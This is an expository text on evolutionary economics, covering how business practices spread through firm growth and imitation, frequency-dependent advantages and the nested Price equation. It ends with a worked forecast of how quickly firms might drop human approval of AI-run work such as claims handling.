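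In the 1988 simulation by Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo, firms invest and learn while they compete for market share. New equipment reaches its full productivity only after a firm has gained skill by using it, and some of that skill leaks to rivals. An early adopter can therefore lose customers while it is still learning, so s can be negative in the first years of a practice that later does well. A firm that waits can gain some of the skill without using the equipment, but it falls behind if it waits too long.

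### Copying that produces the replicator equation

Copying can make practices spread according to the replicator equation even if no firm grows. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) models a population of people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, each person sees what one other person did and earned, and remembers nothing earlier. Schlag looked for rules of behaviour that never lower the average payoff, whatever each action's payoff probabilities. The best such rule is to change actions only by copying, never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

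Suppose bakeries' margins always lie between −20% and 30%, a range of 50 points. A baker with a 5% margin who visits one with a 15% margin copies her with probability 10/50, or 20%. Luck doesn't change the net rate of copying. If the second baker instead earns 30% or 0% with equal chances, the first copies her half the time after a good year and never after a bad one, which is 25% on average. The second copies the first with probability 5/50 after a bad year and never after a good one, which is 5% on average. The difference is still 20 percentage points.

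In a large population, the share of each action follows the replicator equation, changing in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff. Payoffs replace growth rates, so the equation can apply even if every bakery stays the same size. The earlier case fits this equation, since a 10-point margin advantage and three visits every two years give a q of 0.30.

A small change to the imitation rule can spread the worse practice. Many models assume that people copy anyone who did better, however small the difference. Suppose a safe method always earns 0% and a risky one earns 30% with probability 0.45 and −20% with probability 0.55. The risky method is better on average, earning 2.5%. But when bakers using the two methods meet, the one using the safe method has done better 55% of the time, so more bakers leave the risky method than join it. Schlag shows that in a very large population everybody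 ends up with the worse method. Under his proportional rule, the better method spreads.

Real people may not copy in exact proportion to payoffs. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) cites experiments in which a rule with some random error describes copying best, and shows that rules that aren't linear in the payoff difference don't lead to the replicator equation. For a single practice with fixed odds of profit and loss, the curve is still logistic if bakers meet at random. But the link between profit and speed changes, so doubling the practice's margin advantage may not double q.

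### Telling copying from growth in data

Growth and copying produce the same curve for a practice's share, so telling them apart requires data on individual firms. In the next table, the odds of a practice rise at 0.34 a year in three towns, for different reasons.

| Practice's share of sales | Growth only | Copying only | s = 0.04, q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
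| A year later | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| – from firms that used it all year | 13.5% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| – from firms that switched to it | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

We can estimate s by comparing the sales growth of firms that used the practice all year with that of firms that didn't use it at all, including firms that closed. If no firms entered, subtracting s from the yearly rise in the logarithm of the odds gives q. In the third town, q is 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30.

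Yearly comparisons work best here too, because a comparison over ten years leaves out the firms that did badly with the practice and dropped it, and so overestimates s.

A forecaster without records of individual firms can compare the practice's share of sales with its share of firms. Growth raises the share of sales and leaves the share of firms almost unchanged, while copying raises both. The comparison is rough, because if the largest firms adopt first, the practice's share of sales rises faster than its share of firms even without any growth.

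Most studies of selection have the other data such a test needs but don't record practices. Dosi and colleagues, for example, count imitation among the changes inside firms, so their figures don't separate copying from other learning.

### Copying the profitable, the admired and the common

In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws a stronger conclusion from S-shaped curves, arguing that people mostly copy one another instead of working out for themselves which practice is best.

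His argument compares two models. In the first, each person gets one noisy piece of evidence a year about a new practice and switches only if the evidence is strong enough. If the evidence favours the practice by half a standard deviation on average, and people act only on evidence of more than one standard deviation either way, 31% adopt in the first year, 50% have the practice after two years and 62% after three. The share levels off at 82% because a few users always get misleading evidence and switch back. Adoption is fastest at the start. In the second model, people copy others, and the curve is S-shaped, with a slow start. Most of the curves in more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread are S-shaped. A mixture of the two models produces an S-shaped curve only if copying is strong enough.

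Henrich concedes that other models could produce S-curves. Some economists get them by assuming that people differ in their dislike of risk, an approach he finds too dependent on special assumptions. His own models leave out growth. That matters little in a study that counts farmers or doctors, but a practice's share of sales can follow an S-curve through growth alone, without any copying.

The speed at which a practice spreads is often better evidence of whether it spread by imitation or growth than the shape of its adoption curve. In two Iowa communities, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and six more to reach 99%. For growth alone to raise a practice's share of sales from 20% to 99% in six years, its users' sales would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year relative to everyone else's.

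Henrich describes several reasons for copying that need not be related to profit. A practice may appeal to people. They may copy someone they admire, as when small farmers in the Netherlands took up large farmers' methods that didn't suit small farms. Or they may copy the majority. In rural Korea, where the government promoted several kinds of contraception equally, one village would mostly choose the pill and another the IUD, which is hard to explain if each family compared costs and benefits.

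Copying the majority slows a practice while it is rare, which is Henrich's explanation for the hybrid corn's long wait. (Better seed or a larger supply of it, the kinds of change Metcalfe describes, could have had the same effect.) In his model, the imitation rate becomes

q = b(1 − c) + c(2x − 1),

where b is the practice's own pull and c is the weight that people give to the majority. With b at 0.10 and c at 0.15, q is negative until the practice has 22% of the market, so a rare practice dies out unless something else supports it. If its users also outgrow others by 0.04, the threshold falls to 8%. Henrich notes that officials who pay people to adopt an innovation often expect it to spread unaided once it has reached 20% to 30%.

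Copying of this sort can make an unprofitable practice common. Suppose order bakers grow 5 points a year more slowly than other bakers, but an admired chef recommends their bread, so q is still 0.30. The log odds then rise by 0.25 a year, and order baking reaches half the market in about 18 years. Every adopter loses customers by switching, but this selection against the practice is weaker than the copying that spreads it.

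Whether markets choose the profitable practice therefore depends on why firms copy. Mansfield's results suggest that profit guides the purchase of machinery, whose costs and savings an owner can calculate. Reputation probably counts for more where the benefits are hard to measure, as with management styles. Even an owner who copies only profitable firms may pick up the wrong practice from one that was lucky. A forecaster should estimate s separately, even when q is much larger, because a practice with a negative s may collapse once the fashion passes.

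### Imperfect copies

A copied practice often works less well than the original, because the copier sees the result but not the skill behind it. Suppose every copy of order baking adds 5 points of margin instead of the original's 10. Copiers then outgrow non-users by 0.02 instead of 0.04, and under Schlag's rule other bakers are half as likely to copy them. The practice takes about 22 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, instead of the 13.5 it would take with perfect copies. By then, the original users have about 2% of the market and copiers have about 48%. An estimate of s or q from the original users alone would be about twice the value that applies to the typical user.

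That example assumes that a copy of a copy is no worse than the first copy. If each round of copying lost half of the remaining advantage, the practice would spread more and more slowly, and many firms might end up claiming to use it while getting little of its advantage. Copying by reputation makes this more likely, because nobody checks whether the copy works.

Copying errors sometimes help, as Alchian noted, and a lucky error is more likely when there are more copiers. Henrich later built a related model in which the rate of technological change depends on a group's size, how connected it is and how its members learn. He applied it to prehistoric Tasmania.

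Imperfect copying also makes it harder to count users. A bakery may advertise "baked to order" and still bake most of its bread at dawn. A survey that asks owners whether they bake to order would count it as a user, and so would overstate q and understate s. Asking owners what fraction of their bread they bake after a customer orders it would avoid most of this error.

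## When a practice's advantage depends on how common it is

The first bakery in town to bake to order gets all the customers who want fresh bread, while the twentieth shares them with nineteen others. Besides fading with age or weakening through poor copying, a practice's growth advantage can change as more firms adopt it. Economists and biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness.

### Finding where the share stops

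The selection coefficient is now a function of the practice share, s(x), and the replicator equation for two groups becomes

dx/dt = s(x) x (1 − x).

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens at 0% and 100%, where one group has no firms, and at any share where s(x) = 0, because users and non-users then grow equally fast. These shares are called rest points, and a rest point is stable if the share returns to it after a small disturbance.

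Suppose the users' growth advantage is s(x) = 0.10 − 0.25x, where x is their share. The advantage is zero at 40%. At 39%, users grow 0.25 percentage points a year faster than other firms, so their share rises, and at 41% they grow 0.25 points slower, so it falls. The share settles at 40% and both practices survive.

Now suppose that s(x) = −0.05 + 0.20x, which is zero at 25%. At 24%, users grow slightly slower than others and lose share, which slows them further. At 26%, they grow slightly faster and gain share, which increases their advantage. This rest point is unstable and is a tipping point, below which the practice dies out and above which it spreads to the whole market.

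The rest point is therefore stable if the slope of s(x) there is negative and unstable if it is positive. Near the rest point, the share's distance from it changes at a yearly rate of x(1 − x) times the slope. The distance halves about every 12 years in the falling example and doubles about every 18 in the rising one. In the rising example, two towns that start at 24% and 26% would reach only about 23% and 27% after twenty years, so few observers would guess that they are heading for opposite ends.

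If s(x) is a straight line, a forecaster needs only s(0), the advantage when the practice is rare, and s(1), the advantage when nearly everyone uses it. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) classifies the possible outcomes by these two values.

| Advantage when rare | Advantage when nearly universal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The practice takes the whole market |
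| Negative | Negative | The practice dies out |
| Positive | Negative | Both practices survive |
| Negative | Positive | The starting share decides |

In the last two rows, the rest point is at s(0) / (s(0) − s(1)). A curved s(x) can have several rest points. For example, a practice might lose money below 10% of the market because it has too few suppliers, do well between 10% and 60%, and become overcrowded above 60%. It would then have a tipping point at 10% and a stable share at 60%.

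Chance can change these outcomes in small markets. Traulsen and Hauert report that when the equation predicts coexistence, the average time until chance eliminates one type grows exponentially with population size. Two practices could coexist almost indefinitely among a thousand bakeries, but a few closures could eliminate one of them in a town with six.

Copying can also change where the share settles. If bakers copy only in proportion to the difference in profit, copying stops when profits are equal, so the share still settles at 40% but gets there sooner. If fashion adds a constant 0.05 to the growth of the odds, the share settles at 60%, where bakeries using the practice grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the others.

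### Why an advantage falls or rises

A lower price for all bread leaves the gap between users and non-users of the practice unchanged, so the practice's advantage shrinks only if users lose more than non-users.

Order bakers may compete mainly with one another. If they undercut each other to win the customers who want fresh bread, they pass their cost saving on to those customers while the price of ordinary bread does not fall. They may also run out of customers who care about freshness, or bid up the wages of bakers willing to work unpredictable hours.

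The falling example could arise if ordinary bakeries earn a 10% margin and order bakers earn 35% while they are rare. Order bakers' margin then falls by 6.25 points for each 10 points of market share they gain. With a growth response of 0.4, their lead in growth is 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.625x), or 0.10 − 0.25x, where x is their market share.

A practice's advantage grows as it spreads if its users benefit one another. A lone order baker may have to bring in a repairer from the city, while a town with many order bakers can support its own. If the bakers all use the same ordering app, a customer who learns it at one shop can use it at the others.

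Growth can also lower costs directly. Metcalfe draws on the Kaldor–Verdoorn principle that productivity rises faster where output grows faster. Suppose each extra point of growth cuts a firm's costs by half a point of its price, and the growth response is 0.4. A group of firms that outgrows its rivals by 2 points a year gains 1 point of margin on them, which adds 0.4 points to its lead in growth. If the lead keeps growing in this proportion each year, it reaches about 5 points after five years. No firm can cut costs like this forever, but a modest early lead may grow a good deal first.

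The effect of increasing returns also depends on whose size produces them. If costs fall with a firm's own size, a large bakery that bakes in advance may keep out a better practice used only by small ones. If costs fall with the combined size of all the firms using a practice, as when they share a repairer, the practice has a tipping point. If costs fall with the size of the town's whole bread trade, everyone benefits and s doesn't change.

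A practice below its tipping point needs outside help to spread. In the rising example, order bakers with 1% of the market fall behind by 4.8 points a year, so a subsidy would have to add at least 12 points to their margins to start them growing. A single chain with 30% of the town's sales could also take the practice past its tipping point in a day by switching to it.

### How a practice can win while profits fall

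The discount vouchers in the earlier example spread while average growth fell. Average profit can fall in the same way when each firm's profit depends on what its rivals do.

Suppose each bakery has one nearby rival and must decide whether to open on Sundays. The table gives its profit margin.

| | Rival closed on Sundays | Rival open on Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery closed on Sundays** | 10% | 4% |
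| **Bakery open on Sundays** | 14% | 7% |

A bakery earns a higher margin by opening on Sunday whether its rival stays closed (14 against 10) or also opens (7 against 4). But most of the Sunday customers come from the rival, who loses 6 points when the opener gains 4. Economists call a game like this a prisoner's dilemma. If bakeries are paired at random, the margins change as Sunday opening spreads.

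| Share of bakeries open on Sundays | Margin if open | Margin if closed | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 7% | 8.75% |
| 100% | 7% | 4% | 7% |

Bakeries that open on Sundays earn margins 3 to 4 points higher than the rest, however common Sunday opening becomes, so the practice takes over and the average margin falls by 3 points. No owner then gains by closing on Sundays again, because that would cut the bakery's margin from 7% to 4%.

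*The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows that average fitness need not rise in games like this one. With a growth response of 0.4 and half the bakeries open on Sundays, the variance of growth adds 0.005 points a year to the average, but the spread of Sunday opening lowers every bakery's margin, which subtracts 0.009.

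The average can't fall in this way if paired firms always split their joint profit equally, because neither firm can gain at its partner's expense. *The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* (2014) describes such partnership games, in which selection raises the average, as a model of how genes evolve.

Selection can also push a practice past the share that gives the best average outcome, even without a prisoner's dilemma. In the order-baking example, the average margin across the town is 10% when nobody bakes to order and 12.5% when order bakers have a fifth of the market. But order bakers still earn more than others then, so their share keeps growing until it reaches 40%, where everyone is back at 10%. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that living populations also generally do not evolve towards a fitness maximum when fitness depends on frequency.

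A practice's advantage can stay constant while its spread lowers average profit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI when those workers are also customers. Suppose a task costs £100 in wages and £70 with AI, so automating it saves £30. The worker recovers £30 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining £70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses £35 of sales. If ten firms share this loss equally, the firm that automated loses £3.50 of sales and gains £26.50 overall. When all ten automate, each saves £30 per task but loses £35 of sales. In the model, firms automate even when they foresee this, and more competitors make the problem worse because each firm bears less of the loss it causes.

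The model is theoretical, and its result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Some of its other results depend on the cost of integrating AI, which the example ignores.

Selection can spread a practice even though it lowers the profits of every firm that adopts it. Suppose there are only three firms and AI saves just £10 a task. A firm that automates loses £11.67 of sales, so it ends up £1.67 worse off, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that no profit-maximising firm would do it. But each rival also loses £11.67 and saves nothing, so if growth follows profit, a firm that automated would gain market share from both.

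A similar pattern occurs in bacteria. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) discusses cells that make a substance that helps their neighbours take up iron, though making it slows their own growth. In a well-mixed population, cells that make none get the same benefit without the slower growth. Their advantage is the same however common they are, so the producers die out from any starting mix.

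### Rival practices that coexist

Friedman's selection argument also appears in finance, where it implies that irrational traders lose money to rational ones until they are driven out of the market. Zhang (2026) asks in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* when that would happen. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that emotional or trend-following traders create, so they do best when they are rare. As they become more common, they compete away these opportunities. They also supply liquidity and pull prices towards their proper level, which makes trading cheaper for everybody else.

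In Zhang's worked example, the disciplined traders' advantage is 0.6 − 1.6x, where x is their share of the market, so they settle at 37.5% from any starting mix of the two groups. Cutting their costs by 0.1, as algorithmic and AI-based trading might, raises that share to about 44%. The disciplined traders' costs would have to fall by 1.0 for them to drive out the others. Only the difference in costs between the two groups matters, so a tax on all trades would leave the mix unchanged.

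If each group instead makes trading harder for the other, the lead becomes −0.6 + 1.6x, and 37.5% turns into a tipping point. Zhang suggests this could happen if many traders use similar data and models and so trade in the same direction at once. Coexistence is possible in the model, but Zhang has not tested the model on data.

*Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) finds a similar mixture of firms that innovate and firms that don't. The cost of innovation and the value of the market determine their proportions, and a more valuable market supports more innovators. Individual firms can keep switching between the two even when the proportions are steady.

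Some supermarkets charge low prices every day, and others rely on temporary discounts. According to *Supermarket Competition*, everyday low pricing brought higher profits to stores that adopted it, yet stores with promotions survived and competed effectively. Stanford Business School's *Competing Price Strategies Make Supermarkets the Winners* reports that Rajiv Lal and Ram Rao found each type of store benefited from the other's strategy. We would expect this if each format does better when its rivals choose the other one.

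Other evidence suggests that a pricing format's advantage may rise with its local share. The Stanford Daily's *Business school study finds “everyday pricing” less effective* describes a study in which supermarkets tended to match their rivals' pricing, apparently because matching raised demand for all of them. A rising advantage would tip each town towards one format, but both formats could survive nationally because different towns would tip different ways. A national share that stays near 40% could therefore occur whether the advantage falls or rises with local share.

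### Detecting the effect in data

A forecaster can look for frequency dependence by measuring s at different values of x. While a practice is rare, x seldom varies enough within one town for this to work. In the example where s falls as the practice spreads, the share rises from 1% to about 1.6% in five years, and s drops by only 0.15 points. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average growth of 25 users has a standard error of 4 points, which is far too large to detect that drop.

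Comparing towns in the same year works better. Users of the practice should outgrow others by 8.75 percentage points where they have 5% of sales and by 1.25 points where they have 35%. This comparison needs several years of sales data as well as records like those in *Supermarket Pricing Strategies*, which covers every supermarket operating in the United States in 1998 and the pricing strategy each reported.

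A town that adopts a practice late helps to show why the practice's advantage has shrunk elsewhere. If non-users everywhere have improved their methods, the advantage will be small in that town too. If the cause is crowding, the town's first users will still get nearly all of the original advantage.

Towns also differ in ways that attract a practice. If order baking is common in rich towns because rich customers like it, s would seem to rise with x even if crowding were reducing it. An accident within one town gives cleaner evidence. Suppose a fire closes the largest order bakery and cuts the practice's share from 40% to 30%. In the falling example, the remaining users would start to outgrow other bakeries by 2.5 points a year. If the two practices were equally good at every share, they would grow no faster than the rest.

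### Why early success is a poor guide

When a practice has only 1% of the market, we can estimate its advantage s at a share near zero, but we learn almost nothing about how s changes as the practice spreads. The next table compares the example in which s falls with one in which s stays at 0.10.

| Years after reaching 1% | Share if s = 0.10 − 0.25x | Share if s stays at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9% | 11% |
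| 50 | 27% | 60% |
| 75 | 37% | 95% |
| 100 | 39% | Over 99% |

The two practices' market shares are hard to tell apart for the first 25 years, but by the end one has two fifths of its market and the other has nearly all of its own.

Something similar may have misled observers of American supermarkets. When Wal-Mart started selling groceries, many expected its rivals to switch en masse to everyday low prices, but they did not. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) attributes this to the cost of changing format, which a study of every American supermarket from 1994 to 2000 estimated was six times as high for switching to everyday low prices as for switching away from them. A high switching cost would limit copying even if the advantage never changed, so the case is better evidence that early forecasts can be wrong than that crowding reduces an advantage.

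Even with a second measurement, a small error can greatly change the forecast of the final share. Suppose a forecaster correctly measures s as 9.75 points at a 1% share and 7.5 points at a 10% share. A straight line through the two measurements gives the right final share, 40%. But if the second measurement is one point too low, the line gives 28%, and if it is one point too high, the line gives 71%.

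Early failure can also mislead. The practice with a tipping point at 25% looks like a failure when it has 1% of the market, and a forecaster who dismissed it would be right unless a large chain adopted it.

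## Selection within firms and between firms

A large firm seldom uses a practice in every department. In an insurance company, some departments may have a second person check every claim before paying it, while others pay claims unchecked. If the company outgrows its rivals, all its practices gain market share. Selection also happens within the company, as managers move staff and money from some departments to others. Andersen notes that selection resembles natural selection at some levels and deliberate choice at others, and that the Price equation covers both.

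### Splitting the learning effect again

For a population of firms, the Price equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i) + E(w_i Δz_i).

Here z_i is the fraction of firm i's business that goes through departments with careful review, and Δz_i is the change in that fraction. But z_i is itself an average over departments, so the Price equation applies to it as well. Let z_ij be 1 if department j of firm i uses careful review and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_ij be the department's growth factor divided by its firm's. Then

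Δz_i = Cov_i(w_ij, z_ij) + E_i(w_ij Δz_ij),

where the subscript i on Cov and E means that we count only the departments of firm i, each in proportion to its size. Putting this into the equation for firms gives the nested Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i) + E[w_i Cov_i(w_ij, z_ij)] + E[w_i E_i(w_ij Δz_ij)].

- Cov(w_i, z_i) is selection between firms.
- E[w_i Cov_i(w_ij, z_ij)] is selection within firms, which the simple equation counts as learning.
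- E[w_i E_i(w_ij Δz_ij)] is change inside departments.

If departments consist of teams, we can split the last term again. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes that Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton noticed that the equation could be applied to its own last term, and that nearly all modern work on group selection derives from theirs. The units inside a firm can be of any kind. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes a version with separate terms for human staff and AI agents.

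Suppose two insurers, Northern and Southern, are the same size. Departments with careful review handle 80% of Northern's business and 20% of Southern's. Customers like having their claims settled correctly, so Northern grows by 10% in a year and Southern by 4%. But inside both firms, careful departments settle fewer claims per person, and managers favour the faster ones. By the end of the year, careful departments handle 76% of Northern's business and 17% of Southern's. No department changes its method, so the last term is zero.

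The industry grows by 7%, and Northern's market share rises from 50% to 51.4%. Selection between firms raises careful review's share of the industry's business by 0.84 points, which is Northern's 1.4-point gain in market share times the 60-point difference between the firms in their use of careful review. Selection within firms lowers it by 3.51 points, which is the sum of the 4-point and 3-point declines inside the two firms, weighted by their new market shares (0.514 × 4 + 0.486 × 3). Careful review therefore falls from 50% of the industry's business to 47.3%, even though the firm that uses it more grows faster. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same two terms for any population of two types divided into groups.

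Across both firms combined, the careful departments grew by 1.3% and the others by 12.7%, so careful review lost share. A forecaster who compared only the firms would predict the opposite, because a firm's growth is 1 point higher for every 10 points of careful review. That suggests an s of 0.10 and a rise from 50% to 90% of the market in 22 years.

### What would reverse the result

The practice would become more common if the firms differed more in growth or in their use of it, or if managers stopped favouring the faster departments.

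| Case | Between firms (points) | Within firms (points) | Careful review after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +0.84 | −3.51 | 47.3% |
| Northern grows by 35% | +3.89 | −3.56 | 50.3% |
| Firms start at 95% and 5% | +1.89 | −1.04 | 50.8% |
| Each firm loses only half a point | +0.84 | −0.50 | 50.3% |

When Northern grows by 35%, the share of careful review falls inside both firms but rises overall, because most careful departments belong to the faster-growing firm. Andersen describes the same effect for people who cooperate in groups. Cooperators can become a smaller fraction of every mixed group while their total number rises, if groups with many of them grow much faster than average. In the insurance example, careful review gains overall only if Northern grows more than 28 percentage points faster than Southern. At a growth response of 0.4, Northern's profit margin would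 have to be 70 points higher than Southern's, which is hardly possible.

The third row assumes that one more point of careful review affects a firm's growth as much as before, and that careful departments trail the others in their own firm by as much as before. The result changes because more of the variance in careful review now lies between the firms. The share is 36% in the original example and 81% when the firms are at 95% and 5%. Selection within firms depends on differences between departments, so it has little effect in a firm where 95% of them work the same way. With these growth differences, selection within firms and selection between firms cancel when about 70% of the variance lies between firms.

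Managers have the most direct control over the last row. They would have to cut the loss inside firms by more than three quarters, for instance by paying and promoting people for settling claims correctly as well as for the number they settle. Andersen discusses a related idea from game theory, in which some members of a group punish those who don't cooperate, even though punishing leaves them worse off. Simulations suggest that this could have helped cooperation to evolve among humans. In a firm, punishing is part of a manager's paid job, so the manager need not lose anything by doing it.

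### Evidence from competing firms

Careful review raises a problem similar to one familiar to biologists and anthropologists. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* explains that cooperation within a group tends to decay because anyone can gain by leaving the effort to others, even though members of cooperative groups do better than members of uncooperative ones. Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson are among the main proponents of cultural group selection, the theory that competition between groups with different customs sustains cooperation. Jeroen van den Bergh and John Gowdy urged economists in 2009 to apply group selection to organisations and institutions.

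Direct tests are scarce. Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) reports that Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested and confirmed predictions of the theory. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson estimated from how often tribal groups in Papua New Guinea died out that selection among them would take centuries to spread a custom. Firms close far more often than tribes die out, so they should be better for testing the theory.

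Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, asked whether workers become more cooperative when their firms face more competition. They measured cooperativeness by whether people say that others can generally be trusted. Their manuscript describes four tests.

In a 2004 survey of 614 American workers, those in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales were more likely to say that people can usually be trusted. A share 10 percentage points smaller went with a 1.9-point higher chance of saying so. This could reflect other differences between industries, so the researchers also studied American states that let in out-of-state banks at different dates from the 1970s on. More firms opened and closed after each reform. Trust changed little for three years and then began to rise, and a reform raised the proportion of trusting people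 by an estimated 1.6 points a year. However, easier credit might have raised trust in some way other than through competition between firms.

The third test followed individual Germans between 2003 and 2013. On average, their trust rose when they moved to a more competitive industry and fell when they moved to a less competitive one. Earlier rises in trust did not predict a move to a competitive industry, which counts against the explanation that trusting people seek out such jobs.

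The last test was an experiment with students in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, every player received €10 and chose how much to put in a pot shared with a new anonymous partner. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so each euro a player put in cost that player a net 25 cents. The median contribution started at about €2 and fell below €1. In a second version, a pair received its pot only if it had put in at least as much as a randomly chosen rival pair. The median in this version rose above €6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of these players said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the version without rivals.

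These results suggest that competition changes how people behave inside groups, but they don't show that cooperative firms outgrow others, because none of the tests measures a firm's growth. In the experiment, no pair could expand or disappear, but rivalry changed which contribution earned a player the most. A selfish player who expects the other three to contribute €10 does best by contributing €10 as well. The evidence is therefore mainly about the loss within firms, which competition may reduce by making free-riding more costly for everybody. VoxEU's *Competition builds trust* gives much the same explanation, that firms with many free-riders do badly and that this costs them more when competition is intense.

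### Staff who move and rivals who copy

One objection to group selection is that groups don't stay different for long enough. Suppose each insurer replaces a tenth of its staff every year with people from the industry at large, who keep their old habits. The difference between Northern and Southern shrinks from 60 points to 54 after one year and 35 after five. If their growth gap shrinks in proportion, selection between firms falls over those five years from 0.84 points a year to 0.29. Copying between the firms would have a similar effect.

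This objection is strong for genes, because a migrant can't exchange them for local ones, but a new employee can adopt the habits of the new firm. If every new employee did so, firms would stay as different as before, however freely staff moved. The German results partly fit this, since the attitudes of people who changed industry shifted toward those of the new one. But the shift was far from complete, and 71% of the whole sample gave the same answer about trust five years apart.

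Copying can also help the practice. If Southern copies careful review because Northern is doing well, selection between the firms weakens, but careful review spreads faster. Henrich counts copying successful groups as a form of cultural group selection, along with people's preference for joining them. In the Price equation, Southern's new reviews would instead count as change inside departments.

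### Drawing the groups

The size of each effect depends on how the researcher groups the departments. Andersen points out that the nested equation works just as well if we sort firms by the first letter of their names. If we sorted the insurers' departments alphabetically and each group was a fair sample of the industry, selection between groups would be zero and selection within groups −2.67 points. If we put all the careful departments in one group and all the others in another, the two figures would be reversed. The total is the same for every grouping, so we can't use the equation to decide which grouping is right.

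Real groupings can also overlap. A factory belongs to both a firm and a country, and a multinational firm operates in several countries. Andersen suggests analysing such groupings separately, and choosing them to test a theory of why group members affect one another. Departments of one insurer share a reputation and a budget, which is a reason to group them by firm.

Even a sensible grouping can mislead, as the next table shows. In its right-hand column, careful departments grow by 12% and others by 2%, regardless of which firm they belong to.

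| | Original example | Firm makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Northern, careful departments | 4.5% | 12% |
| Northern, other departments | 32.0% | 2% |
| Southern, careful departments | −11.6% | 12% |
| Southern, other departments | 7.9% | 2% |
| Northern as a whole | 10% | 10% |
| Southern as a whole | 4% | 4% |
| Selection between firms | +0.84 points | +0.84 points |
| Selection within firms | −3.51 points | +1.50 points |

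Selection between firms is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column Northern grows faster only because it has more of the departments that would grow fast in any firm.

A regression can distinguish the two cases. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) notes that splitting selection by groups is much like Lande and Arnold's method for several traits, with the group's average as one of the traits. We regress each department's growth on its own use of careful review and on its firm's overall use. In the original example, using careful review lowers a department's growth by 23.5 points, while belonging to a firm that uses it everywhere, rather than nowhere, adds 33.5. In the right-hand column, a department gains 10 points from its own careful review and nothing from its firm's, so only the original example gives evidence that the firm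 matters.

### Whether the firm level adds anything

Some theorists reject group selection. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* summarises their argument that free-riders always do better than cooperators in the same group and that clear instances of group selection are very rare. Others think it was common enough in human history to explain why people help strangers. Still others think it is one of several forces whose relative strength determines the outcome.

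A more technical version of the objection is that accounts of individuals already contain everything. This is true in the insurance example, where the total growth of careful departments and of the others gives the fall from 50% to 47.3% without any mention of firms. Defenders can hardly dispute the arithmetic, since the nested equation is an identity like the simple one.

The department accounts are enough to measure how fast careful review is declining, and they are safer for this than a comparison of firms. But they are a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. If Northern started promoting people for accuracy, so that its careful departments grew as fast as its others, the total growth of careful departments would rise from 1.3% to 5.7%. The 5.7% figure depends on Northern's 10% growth and on the share of the industry's careful departments that are at Northern, so a forecaster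 can calculate it only by keeping accounts for both firms.

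## Estimating how fast autonomous AI operation could spread

The practice to forecast is the removal of human approval from an activity. An insurer can use AI in its claims department and still have people approve every payment. A clerk might ask a chatbot to summarise a claim before deciding what to pay, or approve a payment that an AI system proposes. The department has autonomous AI operation only if the system pays claims without a person approving each one.

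A forecaster should choose one activity in one market, such as claims handling at a country's home insurers. The practice share, x, is the fraction of that market's sales for which an AI system does the activity without anyone approving its decisions. An insurer that handles half its claims this way counts as a user for half its sales.

No published survey seems to record what share of an industry's sales runs without human approval, and figures on AI use are a poor guide to it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* describes a survey of owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. In 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 18% used agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out several steps on their own, and some of those owners presumably still approve the results. The calculations here assume that the share starts at 1%, and they illustrate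 the method rather than predict a date.

### What removing approval is worth

Nobody seems to have measured how much a firm's profit margin rises when it removes human approval. Unless faster service brings in new customers, the gain can't exceed what approval costs. Suppose an insurer spends £6 of every £100 in premiums on staff who approve payments. If automatic checks cost £1 and the extra mistakes cost £2, dropping approval raises its margin by 3 percentage points.

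The gain could be much larger where AI has made the rest of the work cheap. For example, a translation agency might charge £100 for a document and pay a person £20 to approve the text. If competition from AI pushes the price down to £40 and the approver still costs £20, approval goes from 20% of sales to 50%. An agency that drops it would then gain 50 percentage points of margin, less the cost of mistakes and any discount customers want for unchecked text.

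The true advantage is unknown, so the next table uses values of 5, 10 and 30 points. It shows the time needed to rise from 1% to 50% of the market. The last column also includes copying, at an imitation rate, q, of 0.5.

| Extra margin | s at a growth response of 0.8 | Years by growth alone | Years by growth alone at a response of 0.4 | Years with copying (response 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.04 | 115 | 230 | 8.5 |
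| 10 points | 0.08 | 57 | 115 | 7.9 |
| 30 points | 0.24 | 19 | 38 | 6.2 |

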